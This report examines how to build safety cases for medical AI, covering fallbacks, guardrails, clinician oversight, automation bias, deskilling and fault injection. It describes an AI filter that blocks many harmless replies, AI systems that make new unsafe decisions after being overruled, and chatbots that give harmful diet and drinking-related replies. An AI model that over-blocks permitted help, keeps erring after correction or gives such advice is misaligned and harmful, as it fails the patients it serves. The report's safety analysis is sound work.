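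Two American trials ran a similar check on how many prompts each participant was assigned. Oralytics sent prompts to encourage toothbrushing, and MiWaves sent prompts to help young adults use less cannabis. In both, a reinforcement learning algorithm decided twice a day whether to send each participant a prompt. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) describes how the trials checked whether the algorithm had assigned anyone too many or too few. MiWaves automated these checks and could total the prompts over seven days. Neither trial found an unreasonable number.

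MiWaves had a real case of wrong selection. On its first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants, but nobody passed this information to the algorithm. The algorithm's list of participants no longer matched the real one, so it assigned some participants treatments meant for others. The developers fixed the fault within a day. The mix-up probably did little harm because the choice was only between a prompt and no prompt, but the same fault could have been fatal in a system that chose medicines.

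Some trials deliver modules at random to learn when each one helps. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* describes the first HeartSteps trial, in which the app randomised walking suggestions up to five times a day for 37 adults over 42 days. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* sets out a year-long successor that also randomised motivational messages. In a third trial, researchers randomised notifications about mood, activity and sleep each week for 1,565 medical interns over six months (*Assessing Real-Time Moderation for Developing Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions for Medical Interns*).

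These trials resemble an app whose AI knows nothing about its users, so they are useful evidence about average wrong choices but much weaker evidence about the worst ones. The first HeartSteps trial had at most 37 × 42 × 5 = 7,770 decisions. Spread evenly over the fictional app's 480 pairs, that would be 16 deliveries per pair. If none of the 16 did harm, the app's makers could be 95% confident only that the pair harms fewer than about one person in six. The interns' trial had about 40,000 weekly assignments, which would lower that bound to about one in 28. The trials were also designed to measure outcomes such as steps, sleep and mood, not rare harm. Expert review of each pair therefore remains the main evidence, and random delivery can show where the reviewers were too optimistic.

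### Harm from what a message leaves out

Someone with suicidal thoughts can usually do a breathing exercise safely, but the exercise may do harm by replacing something they need more. Suppose 1,000 people in this state open the app (again, the numbers are fictional). At the baseline, without the app, 300 would have contacted a helpline, a doctor or a friend. After the exercise only 250 do, because the other 50 feel they have already sought help. Reviewers who consider only the text of the exercise will miss this harm and pass the exercise.

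This is the main gap in the selection argument. The proof remains valid, but *h*(*m*, *s*) has to include the harm from displacing what the person would otherwise have done. For each pair of module and state, reviewers should ask what someone in that state needs and whether the module makes them less likely to get it. The makers can also put a link to human help on every screen, outside the AI's control. The link helps people who are looking for a way to reach someone, but not people whom a nurse would otherwise have phoned.

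A severity scale can help reviewers take omissions seriously. *MedFailBench* (Ozkan, 2026) grades 44 synthetic examples of bad medical AI answers from 1, for awkward wording, to 5, for unsafe advice or false reassurance. An answer that could delay urgent care gets a 4. The most common labelled failure is a missed need for urgent care, with 16 examples. One doctor created and graded the examples, so the count doesn't measure how often such failures happen in practice.

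The choice of baseline can hide an omission. In 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) closed its helpline after more than 20 years while promoting Tessa as a resource, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). NEDA's chief executive later said the two decisions were separate. A Tessa reply that offers no human contact seems harmless compared with having neither service, but it looks much worse compared with the helpline, which tens of thousands of people had used each year.

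### What people see when the AI is down

The default module has to be acceptable in every state, because an app whose AI has failed may be unable to determine which state a user is in. The fictional app could use as its default any module that passed in all twelve states.

The Oralytics clinical trial provides real-world evidence about defaults. It ran for ten months from September 2023, with 79 participants who each took part for 70 days. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists the failures and how the system responded.

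| Failure | Days | Participants affected each day | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI service went down | 4 | 23 or 24 | The phone followed the last schedule it had saved |
| The AI could not read its own database | 3 | 1, 1 and 5 | The system sent each prompt with a probability of 50% |
| Data about app use did not arrive | 8 | 1 | The algorithm did not learn from the affected data |

Every morning the service planned the next 70 days, so each phone had a saved default schedule that needed neither the AI nor a network connection. Choosing prompts at random was a reasonable fallback because sending a reminder to brush and sending none were both harmless, but an insulin pump could not use such a fallback.

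The fallbacks did not cover a fault in the software between the algorithm and the phones. Although the algorithm was working correctly, this software at one point did not wait long enough for all the schedules and sent some participants blank ones. The checks on prompt numbers covered what the algorithm assigned, not what reached the phones, and staff found the problem only because they noticed that few participants had any prompts scheduled. A blank schedule sent by mistake looks like a decision to send nothing, so makers should count messages where people receive them. A separate engineering fault spoiled the data of seven of the 79 participants.

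### Fixed rules that stop working

Blocking rules are ordinary software, and hospitals have long experience of such software going wrong. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe nine cases in which hospital alerts appeared when they should not have, or failed to appear when they should. A common cause was a list of medication routes that included some by which a drug does not reach the whole body. For example, a reminder to prescribe a heart drug could fail to appear because the patient already uses a similar drug as eye drops.

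A rule can also break without anyone editing it. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists new clinical advice, workflow changes, software releases and new hospital policies among the causes.

People may report an alert that appears too often, but they have nothing to report when one never appears. Counting how often a rule acts can reveal the problem. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* cites a comparison in which all six statistical methods detected known malfunctions in four decision support systems. Counting works less well for rules that rarely act. If a rule normally acts 20 times a week, a week without any action almost certainly means that it has broken. But a working rule that acts once a month on average would still go three months without acting about 5% of the time. The fictional app's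 rule for people in crisis may act this rarely in a small clinic. The makers could test it every day with an artificial user who reports a crisis, and check that only the crisis page appears.

### When the list is no longer finite

The selection argument fails if the AI can write its own text. In 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa for NEDA, added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI. Michigan Public reported that Tessa later advised Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who once had an eating disorder, to eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and told her she could lose one to two pounds a week. This advice, unremarkable for many people, is dangerous for those Tessa was meant to help. NEDA disabled Tessa less than a day after Maxwell sent it screenshots.

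NEDA said that Cass had never told it about the change, but Cass's founder said that NEDA's contract covered it. An earlier complaint was that Tessa had divided snacks into healthy and unhealthy ones. The founder said this came from the scripted text, but a leader of the original research team denied writing it. A safety case that relies on approved modules therefore needs a record of who approved each one and a technical barrier that stops any other text from reaching users.

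Nobody can review every reply a model might generate before the system is used. A 50-word reply drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰ possible forms, and even the tiny fraction that make sense are too many to review. Makers can restrict what the model writes, check each reply before sending it, or stop the model from generating replies when the risk is high.

Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) worked with four mindfulness experts on templates for *MindfulAgents*, a meditation app in which a language model adapts the templates to the user's mood and goals. In a four-week trial with 62 people, those who used the app practised more than a comparison group. The templates limit what the model can write, but it still produces sentences that nobody has reviewed, and practising more is not evidence that a bad session would be harmless.

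*Safety and User Experience* (2025) reports a two-week trial of Woebot Health's app, Woebot, in which 81 adults used a version with generative AI and 79 used one based on rules. A classifier looked for signs that users might harm themselves or others. If it found any, the app withheld the message from the language model and offered a list of helplines. Other checks looked for off-topic messages, banned words and badly formatted replies.

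Afterwards, the researchers read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke their rules against diagnosis, medical advice, offensive language and off-topic answers. By the 3/*n* rule, this supports a claim of fewer than one violation in about 700 replies, if the replies were independent. But the rules did not cover everything that could go wrong. One user said only that they felt hungover, and the app replied that this can mean "having a good time and creating memories". That reply could harm someone with an alcohol problem. The trial also excluded people who had recently attempted suicide or had a plan to, for whom a failure would matter most.

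The generative version summarized users' problems correctly 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the rule-based version. Makers who use only fixed text may have to give up some of this accuracy.

### The FDA's hazard table

By November 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices with AI, but none that used generative AI for mental health, according to its *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The FDA had called the meeting to discuss how to regulate generative AI devices for mental health. In *FDA Perspective* (Scott, 2025), a presentation to the committee, an FDA official applied the hazard analysis of ISO 14971 to these devices. The table summarises the examples.

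| Hazard | What could happen | Harm | Controls suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| The device misses a crisis or responds badly | Delay, a poor response to suicidal or violent thoughts, or failure to report a danger to others | Death, self-harm or harm to others | A crisis escalation plan, automatic emergency detection, "?" |
| The device misidentifies medical symptoms | A physical illness passes for a mental one, and no clinician examines the patient | The illness goes untreated or gets worse | "?" |
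| The device gives inadequate or wrong therapeutic content | Invented advice, failure to notice that symptoms are worsening, or a patient who does not follow the treatment plan | Worsening symptoms, self-harm or suicide | "?" |

The question marks are in the original, probably to invite the committee's suggestions. Many of the entries are omissions, such as a crisis the device misses or an examination that never happens. A filter that only checks for bad sentences would not catch these omissions.

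The committee also wanted evidence on false-negative rates, the share of real safety events that a device fails to recognise. By the 3/*n* rule, supporting a claim that a device misses fewer than 1% of crises would take about 300 crises without a miss.

### Anian withholds generation when risk is high

Anian is a prototype support system for people who are pregnant or have recently had a baby. Wang, Wang and Li (2026), in *A Safety-Gated Multimodal AI Backend for Mental-Health Support*, describe how it decides whether a language model may answer. One set of rules rates the risk in the user's words, and a speech service rates the risk in their voice. Anian takes the higher rating:

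*S* = max(*S*(text), *S*(voice)).

If someone says in a calm voice that they want to hurt themselves, the text rating is high and the voice rating may be "none". Using the higher of the two ratings avoids hiding the danger, as averaging them could. At moderate or high risk, Anian blocks the language model and shows fixed safety text with prompts to seek human support. At lower risk, it chooses a type of support, such as a breathing exercise, and may generate a reply.

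The text rules handled all 233 cases in a stress test correctly. The cases included threats of self-harm, threats to the baby and harmless expressions that sound alarming. Even if all 233 had been high-risk, a perfect score would show only that the rules miss fewer than about 1.3% of similar high-risk cases. The rules may do worse with real users, because the developers knew in advance which kinds of expression the test would contain. Wang and colleagues say that the result does not establish safety in real use.

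Anian's design has two weaknesses that more test cases of the same kind would not reveal. It ranks risk levels from high through moderate, low and none to unknown, so "unknown" counts as the lowest. It also allows generated replies when both ratings are missing, so a crash of both detectors would remove the protection.

The two ratings can also fail together because the same speech service rates the voice and produces the transcript for the text rules. If crying makes the words unclear, the transcript may omit the dangerous phrase, and the voice rating may be wrong too. Wang and colleagues have not yet systematically tested the system with crying, accents or background noise.

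### Rules written by clinicians

Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, make the opposite choice about missing information. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology settled four rules for a chatbot's replies:

- In a crisis or a conversation about self-harm, the reply must include a recognised crisis resource.
- If the user's problems are moderate or worse, the reply must refer them to a licensed professional.
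- The reply must never tell the user how much of a named medicine to take or how to take it.
- In a conversation about self-harm or disordered eating, the reply must not give a numerical target or approve of the behaviour.

The last rule would have prohibited the calorie limit that Tessa gave Maxwell. To apply the rules, a language model answers sixteen factual questions about the conversation, such as whether the user has mentioned self-harm. An exact search for the US emergency numbers 988 and 911 replaces one of its answers. Ordinary software then works out which rules the reply breaks. It passes the reply, adds a line recommending professional help, or replaces it with a fixed message.

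The researchers used a solver to prove seven properties of the rules, and they checked all 393,216 valid combinations of facts. Like the proof of the pump's running-total rule, this work assumes that the inputs are correct, but a language model supplies fifteen of the sixteen facts.

They compared the rules with the same language model acting as a judge, which read the rules and decided for itself.

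| Result | Rules | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Demanded a crisis resource from a reply that already had one | 0 of 65 | 55 of 65 |
| False alarms about a missing crisis resource | 39 of 81 | 23 of 81 |
| Failures to notice a missing crisis resource | 2 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Clearly harmless conversations blocked | 22 of 50 | 4 of 50 |

The rules were easier to inspect but no safer in this test, and they raised more false alarms. Thirteen real violations are too few to compare how often the two methods miss them.

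Most of the unnecessary caution arose because the software assumes the more dangerous answer whenever the language model cannot determine a fact. Lyu and colleagues tested the system on 500 replies to health questions that sounded risky but that most of a panel of AI safety filters had judged harmless. The software left only 56 unchanged, added a referral line to 364, and replaced the other 80. An earlier version had replaced 30. The increase came mainly from rewording the questions to the language model, which made it answer "undetermined" more often. The change in the rules had little effect.

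The researchers also calculated what would have happened under other policies, given the same facts. If unknown facts had counted as harmless, the software would have replaced 24 replies instead of 80. If every conversation with an unknown fact had gone to a person, staff would have had to read 431 of the 500. The clinicians saw these results and kept the cautious policy. Their choice is defensible for a crisis, but the researchers say the system is not ready for users.

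Both Anian and the clinicians' rules end in a fixed message, which is itself a content module, so the selection argument applies to it too. Neither team has established that its message is acceptable. Lyu and colleagues' fixed messages are placeholders, and Wang and colleagues say that theirs still need independent expert review. Nearly half of the cases where nothing was wrong triggered an alarm, so the message must also suit people who are not in danger. If a new mother mentions that she is exhausted and receives a warning about harming her baby, she might stop telling anyone how she feels.

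## Clinicians and operators as the fallback

Many safety cases rely on a person as the last safeguard. The pathologist makes the final decision when using Paige's software, a doctor can reject the AI Clinician's advice, and a nurse takes over from the ventilator's reduced mode. As with any other safeguard, the makers need evidence that the person works against the mistakes the AI actually makes.

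### What the reviewer has to do

Having a clinician review every output protects patients only if the clinician notices the error, knows what should be done instead, has the time and authority to act, and still has the skill to do so. The table applies these conditions to an AI-controlled infusion pump in intensive care.

| The person must | Evidence the safety case needs | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
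| Notice the error | How often staff question wrong outputs when such outputs are rare | After months of good doses, the nurse stops checking them |
| Know better | How accurate unaided staff are on the cases the AI gets wrong | The case is as hard for the nurse as for the AI |
| Have time | The time staff take to detect and correct an error on a busy shift, compared with the time until harm | The nurse is with another patient |
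| Have authority | Records of staff overriding the AI, and tests that an override takes effect | Only a senior doctor may change the setting |
| Still have the skill | Current performance without the AI | Nobody on the shift has set a dose by hand for a year |

The fallback can be weak even when each condition is usually met. Suppose staff notice 90% of the AI's errors and know the right answer in 90% of those cases. Of the cases left after each step, they have time to act in 95%, authority in 95% and the skill in 90% (all figures are fictional). They then correct 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 66%, of the AI's errors, and the other third reach the patient.

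Whether clinicians and operators have the time, authority and skill to take over depends on rotas, rank and training as much as on the individual. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that complex systems often fail because engineers draw the system boundary too narrowly and overlook the organisation around the machine.

Clinicians' authority to overrule an AI also has to make care safer. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replayed hospital admissions and teaching cases to several AI systems, one decision at a time. Clinicians then judged how the systems responded to feedback on 150 of their first errors. Telling the system that its decision was "not accepted" and to reconsider fixed 24.8% of the errors, while explaining the problem, the right action and the reasons fixed 73.6%. But within the next two decisions, a new and unrelated potentially unsafe problem followed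 30.2% of the explained corrections, compared with 19.7% of the bare rejections. The study did not involve live patients, but it suggests that if a safety case relies on a clinician's veto and the AI keeps making decisions after being overruled, somebody has to check those decisions too.

### When reviewers do worse than they would alone

A reviewer can also be worse than no reviewer in one respect, because seeing the AI's answer changes the reviewer's own. Suppose, again with fictional numbers, that clinicians diagnose 10,000 patients and the AI is wrong about 500 of them. Without the AI, clinicians err 10% of the time, both on the cases it gets right and on those it gets wrong. With its advice, they err 4% of the time when the advice is correct and 40% when it is wrong.

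| Cases | Number | Clinicians' errors without the AI | Clinicians' errors with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 9,500 | 950 | 380 |
| AI is wrong | 500 | 50 | 200 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 | 580 |

Errors fall by 42% overall, so the AI would probably be judged a success in an ordinary trial. In the cases the AI gets wrong, errors rise from 50 to 200. If all errors do equal harm, the harm in those cases is four times the baseline, and the system fails the no-increase requirement even though a human reviewed every output.

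The makers could truthfully report that reviewers caught 300 of the AI's 500 errors, but the same clinicians would have got 450 of those 500 cases right without the AI's advice. A catch rate is therefore hard to interpret without their unaided accuracy on the same cases. As with design A, the overall benefit disappears if the AI fails too often, here in more than one case in six.

*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* found a similar split in the diagnosis of ear infections. Primary care doctors and medical students saw suggestions from a fictitious AI, which was wrong on three of 21 images. Their average accuracy rose from 64% to 75% with the suggestions, but the gap in accuracy between images with correct suggestions and images with incorrect ones widened.

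### Experiments with wrong advice

In the best-known experiment, from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists classified correctly.

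| Readers | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half right when the suggestion was wrong. According to the review, these figures should not be applied directly to practice because the AI was simulated. The experiment also compared right advice with wrong advice and included no unaided readings, so it cannot show how far the radiologists fell below their own baseline.

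Training did not prevent automation bias in a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All of them had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group's recommendations were free of errors, and the other's contained deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment.

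That average probably understates the effect of a wrong recommendation. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the difference on the other three would have been about 28 points. NEJM Clinician also reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all, so some doctors will not have seen the errors. Here too, the comparison group had correct AI advice, so the trial does not show how the doctors would have done without any.

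Wrong advice also gets past clinicians in real practice. Chen and colleagues cite a language-model system used in African primary care, where 67 of 115 actively harmful recommendations reached the final clinical documentation.

Clinicians who agree with an AI's wrong answer might have made the same mistake without it, though. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists diagnosed the same cases with and without an AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. Only the other 12 went from a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one.

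This makes the no-increase requirement easier to meet, but it also makes human review less effective as a fallback. The AI added few errors because the pathologists were already getting at least two-thirds of those cases wrong. As with separately written programs, some cases are hard for both the AI and the person checking it, so multiplying the AI's 2.3% error rate by the pathologists' average error rate would greatly underestimate how often both are wrong.

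People are vulnerable to bad advice from other people as well as from machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which doctors received advice written by humans, some of it labelled as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made the doctors less accurate whichever label it carried. If patients previously had a second human reader, the baseline should therefore include the mistakes that such readers pass on to each other.

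The most encouraging result comes from Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. They gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six difficult sepsis cases and asked how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give. Five experts had rated every possible answer in advance. The AI performed poorly on these cases, although it had outperformed clinicians on past patients overall.

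| Advice | Optimal decisions | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than the AI. When the advice was poor, they often chose a neighbouring treatment, such as slightly more fluid than the AI proposed, and these treatments were often optimal. Sivaraman and colleagues think disagreeing with a recommendation made physicians reconsider the case. One participant felt that "someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

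Some over-reliance remained. Physicians picked the exact treatment the AI recommended 18.8 percentage points more often than unaided physicians did, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. None of the three kinds of advice significantly changed the rate of optimal decisions compared with unaided physicians, but this does not show that physicians did no worse. For advice on options to avoid, the results are compatible with a drop in optimal decisions from 47% to about 32%. These figures also average over good and poor advice, while the no-increase requirement concerns only cases where the AI fails.

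In about 7% of cases in a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), AI advice led people to make errors they would not otherwise have made. The experiment did not find these errors to be more frequent under time pressure, perhaps because there were too few to detect a change. But average performance fell by more than time pressure alone would explain, so the researchers concluded that time pressure makes the errors more severe. Tests without time pressure may miss this effect.

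### Whether clinicians lose the skill

All these experiments tested people who could presumably still do the job alone. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) examined whether doctors still can after using AI regularly. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. From then on, the AI was randomly on some days and off on others.

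In the three months before the change, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after it, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without the AI. Each of the 19 doctors had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study compared two periods without randomising patients between them, so something other than the AI may have changed. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of an adenoma, but more of them were men, which raises it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences. Poland also suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study does not report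 how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. Zhou also thinks it unclear whether all the later patients without AI had been randomised to that group.

Doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of colonoscopies with the AI, a higher rate than without it in the same months but lower than in 2021, before it was introduced. The doctors may have lost skill that the AI only partly made up for, or different patients or busier clinics may have lowered the rates both with and without the AI. Whether the AI looks helpful or possibly harmful depends on which comparison is used, although the drop from the 2021 rate could be due to chance.

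In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Norwegian researchers Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no loss of skill among 13 doctors who used AI for a period. They followed the doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after that period, and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
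|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using the AI was statistically significant. Their higher rate afterwards may reflect a different mix of patients and another year or more of practice. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who learned with AI later performed better, but the study included only six endoscopists.

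The two larger studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill is temporary. This is only partly reassuring for a safety case, because an outage affects people who were using the AI just before it failed, which is closer to the Polish situation. The Norwegian results for experienced doctors are also compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is not much smaller than the Polish fall.

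Budzyń and colleagues have since described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials. Until those trials are done, a hospital that relies on its staff as the fallback has to measure for itself how well they perform without the AI.

### Independent first readings and uncertainty cues

One remedy is to have clinicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images alone and then again with an AI's recommendation. Over 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 of their errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to incorrect ones, a net gain of 338 correct diagnoses.

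The result is less impressive where the AI was wrong. Of the 46 cases where clinicians changed a correct diagnosis, the AI had disagreed with that diagnosis in 13 and agreed with it in the other 33. The study's counts imply that the AI disagreed with a correct diagnosis 32 to 46 times, so clinicians abandoned a correct diagnosis they had already committed to in 28% to 41% of those cases. If clinicians who are right 90% of the time gave up a third of their right answers, they would err 40% of the time, as in the fictional example above.

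The study had no group that saw the AI's answer from the start, so it cannot show whether reading first reduces over-reliance. A randomised trial by Everett and colleagues did test AI as both a first and a second opinion. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that both approaches improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but an overall improvement does not show what happens when the AI is wrong.

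A stricter rule would prevent the AI from overriding the clinician's first reading. In cancer screening, for example, the AI could add a suspicious finding but never cancel one the clinician had recorded. False reassurance from the AI could then not cause a missed cancer, although false alarms would send more healthy people for tests. The rule works only if clinicians do the first reading as carefully as they did before the AI was introduced. The makers would have to check this, because Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which doctors detected significantly less when they expected AI support.

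Another remedy is to show doctors how far to trust each answer. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 doctors with AI training to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations with or without two cues to its reliability. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. One cue gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The other gave each recommendation an accuracy rating and a green, amber or red light, based on the average judgement of three language models from different families. Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

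The traffic light is a second safeguard, because other models check the answer. Researchers had planted the errors, and the checking models may detect planted errors more easily than errors they would make themselves. If all the models make the same mistake about a rare disease, the light could be green beside a wrong answer and make the doctor more confident in it. The trial also does not show which of the two cues helped, or whether doctors who saw both did as well as doctors without AI.

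*AI Consilium* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not eliminate the effect.

### Practice without the AI and rehearsed outages

In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled "AI-off" practice, in routine work or simulation, and separate audits of performance with and without the AI. The proposal is sensible, but they report no trial of it. The Polish doctors already performed 47% of their later colonoscopies without the AI. If the AI did cause the fall in detection, that much unaided work did not prevent it. Practice may need feedback on what the doctor missed, which ordinary work rarely provides.

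The University of York's *1.3.1 Validation of safety requirements* applies similar thinking to an autonomous infusion pump for intensive care. It illustrates what engineers might learn from interviewing staff or watching them use a simulated pump:

- Staff need training and regular exposure to keep their core clinical skills, so that they can take over when the pump fails.
- They need to understand the AI's limitations, and their training has to address over-reliance.
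- They must be able to override the pump manually.
- Alerts must tell them what the pump is doing without overwhelming them.
- The hospital should introduce the AI gradually, starting in low-risk areas.

These are requirements, and York does not report whether meeting them keeps patients safe. The doctors in Pakistan had the kind of training the second item calls for, and wrong advice still misled them. A safety case therefore needs measurable versions of these requirements. For instance, "staff can take over" could become "on every shift, each nurse can set the infusion by hand within four minutes".

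The most direct way to test a claim that staff can take over when the AI fails is to rehearse an outage. Real outages provide little practice if the AI is reliable. If it works 99.9% of the time, a nurse on duty for 1,600 hours a year would work without it for less than two hours.

A rehearsal can also reveal problems that tests of one nurse and one pump would miss. In a made-up example, a server failure stops the AI on 12 pumps at once, three nurses are on duty, and each pump takes four minutes to set by hand. Every nurse meets the four-minute requirement, but the last three patients wait 16 minutes. If patients can safely wait only ten minutes, the nurses set only six pumps in time. The hospital would need more staff, or pumps that continue at a safe preset rate until a nurse can set them.

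Staff should do most rehearsals in simulation, because switching off a working AI may put patients at risk. By the 3/*n* rule, about 60 successful rehearsals in a row would support a claim that takeovers fail less than 5% of the time, if the rehearsals resemble real outages, including those at night.

To test whether staff notice a wrong dose from the AI, trainers have to put plausible wrong outputs into simulated cases, mix them with many correct ones, and compare the results with those of staff who treat the same simulated patients without the AI. An announced outage does not test this, because staff already know the AI is off.

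## Measuring the system with its AI component broken

An announced outage tests whether staff can cope without the AI. Engineers can test the rest of the system with fault injection, which replaces the AI's output with faulty output and leaves the guard and the fallback in place. They then measure the resulting harm to people. The results do not depend on how often the AI fails, so engineers can use them directly in the left side of the no-increase requirement, which is the harm when the AI fails in a given way.

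### Six ways to break the AI

The table applies six substitutes to the insulin pump's dosing model.

| Substitute | In the pump | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The model sends no proposals | Whether the timer and the preset rate take over | Every failure in which output still arrives |
| A constant | 0.2 units every time | Whether small errors add up | Errors that come in short bursts |
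| Random values | Anything from 0 to 0.3 units | Whether the software copes with erratic input | Errors that all go in one direction |
| Stale values | Proposals from an hour ago | Whether the pump checks time stamps | Wrong output based on fresh readings |
| Realistic errors | Wrong doses the model proposed in earlier tests, such as during exercise | Harm from the failures most likely to occur | Failures that nobody has recorded |
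| Worst allowed value | 0.3 units every time | Harm from the largest steady error | Harmful sequences of different doses |

Random values are a weak test because random errors partly cancel out, whereas a model that has misjudged the wearer tends to repeat its mistake. Suppose the pump had only its original capping rule. Random proposals between 0 and 0.3 units average 0.15, so after an hour the pump would typically have delivered 0.6 units more than the preset rate. That is enough to lower glucose by 1.2 mmol/L, compared with 4.8 in the hour of capped overdoses.

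An AI that varies its proposals can do more harm than one that always proposes the worst allowed value. With the running-total rule in place, proposing the maximum every time puts the pump 0.5 units ahead of the preset rate, and glucose falls by 1 mmol/L, which is the limit claimed in the safety case. But suppose the model proposes nothing for 25 minutes, which puts the pump 0.5 units behind. Glucose starts to rise, and the wearer injects half a unit by hand. The model then proposes the maximum until the pump is 0.5 units ahead. The wearer has received a whole unit more than the preset rate would have given, and glucose will end up 2 mmol/L lower. Engineers can look for such sequences with a program that tries many and keeps the most harmful.

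Each test also needs a matching baseline run. A simulator can give the same wearer the same meals twice, once with the broken model and once with the preset rate, which no trial on real people can do. The care people received before the AI is harder to simulate, because engineers have to predict when people would have done finger-prick tests and how much insulin they would have injected.

None of the six substitutes affects the glucose sensor, which the model shares with the low-glucose pause. So engineers also have to break the parts that the AI shares with its safeguards.

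### What fault-injection studies have found

Many published studies concern self-driving cars, for which good simulators exist. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) simulated a car that had to cross a one-way street used by five other cars with right of way. They altered the information passing from the car's perception to its controls. In 9,661 crossings with this fault injection, the odds of a collision were 3.09 times those in 8,695 crossings without it. The average closest distance to another car fell from 8.62 metres to 7.02.

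| False information | Odds of a collision, compared with no injection |
|---|---|
| A real car is missing | 5.20 times |
| Part of the view is blank | 4.92 times |
| Cars appear at the wrong angle | 2.52 times |
| A car appears that is not there | 2.23 times |
| Information arrives about 0.3 or 0.6 seconds late | 1.81 times |
| Cars appear nearer or further away than they are | 1.46 times (not statistically significant) |

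These figures probably understate the danger when perception fails. In half of the test conditions, the simulator decided once, at the start of each run, whether to inject the fault, with a probability between 1% and 50%. About four in five of those runs would have had no fault, but they still count towards the results. The figures also compare the car with the same car when its perception works normally, whereas a safety case would need a baseline such as a human driver. The ranking of faults is more useful than the size of their effects. At this junction, missing a real car was more dangerous than seeing an imaginary one, so a guard should concentrate on missed cars. The ranking might be different at another junction or with a less simple controller.

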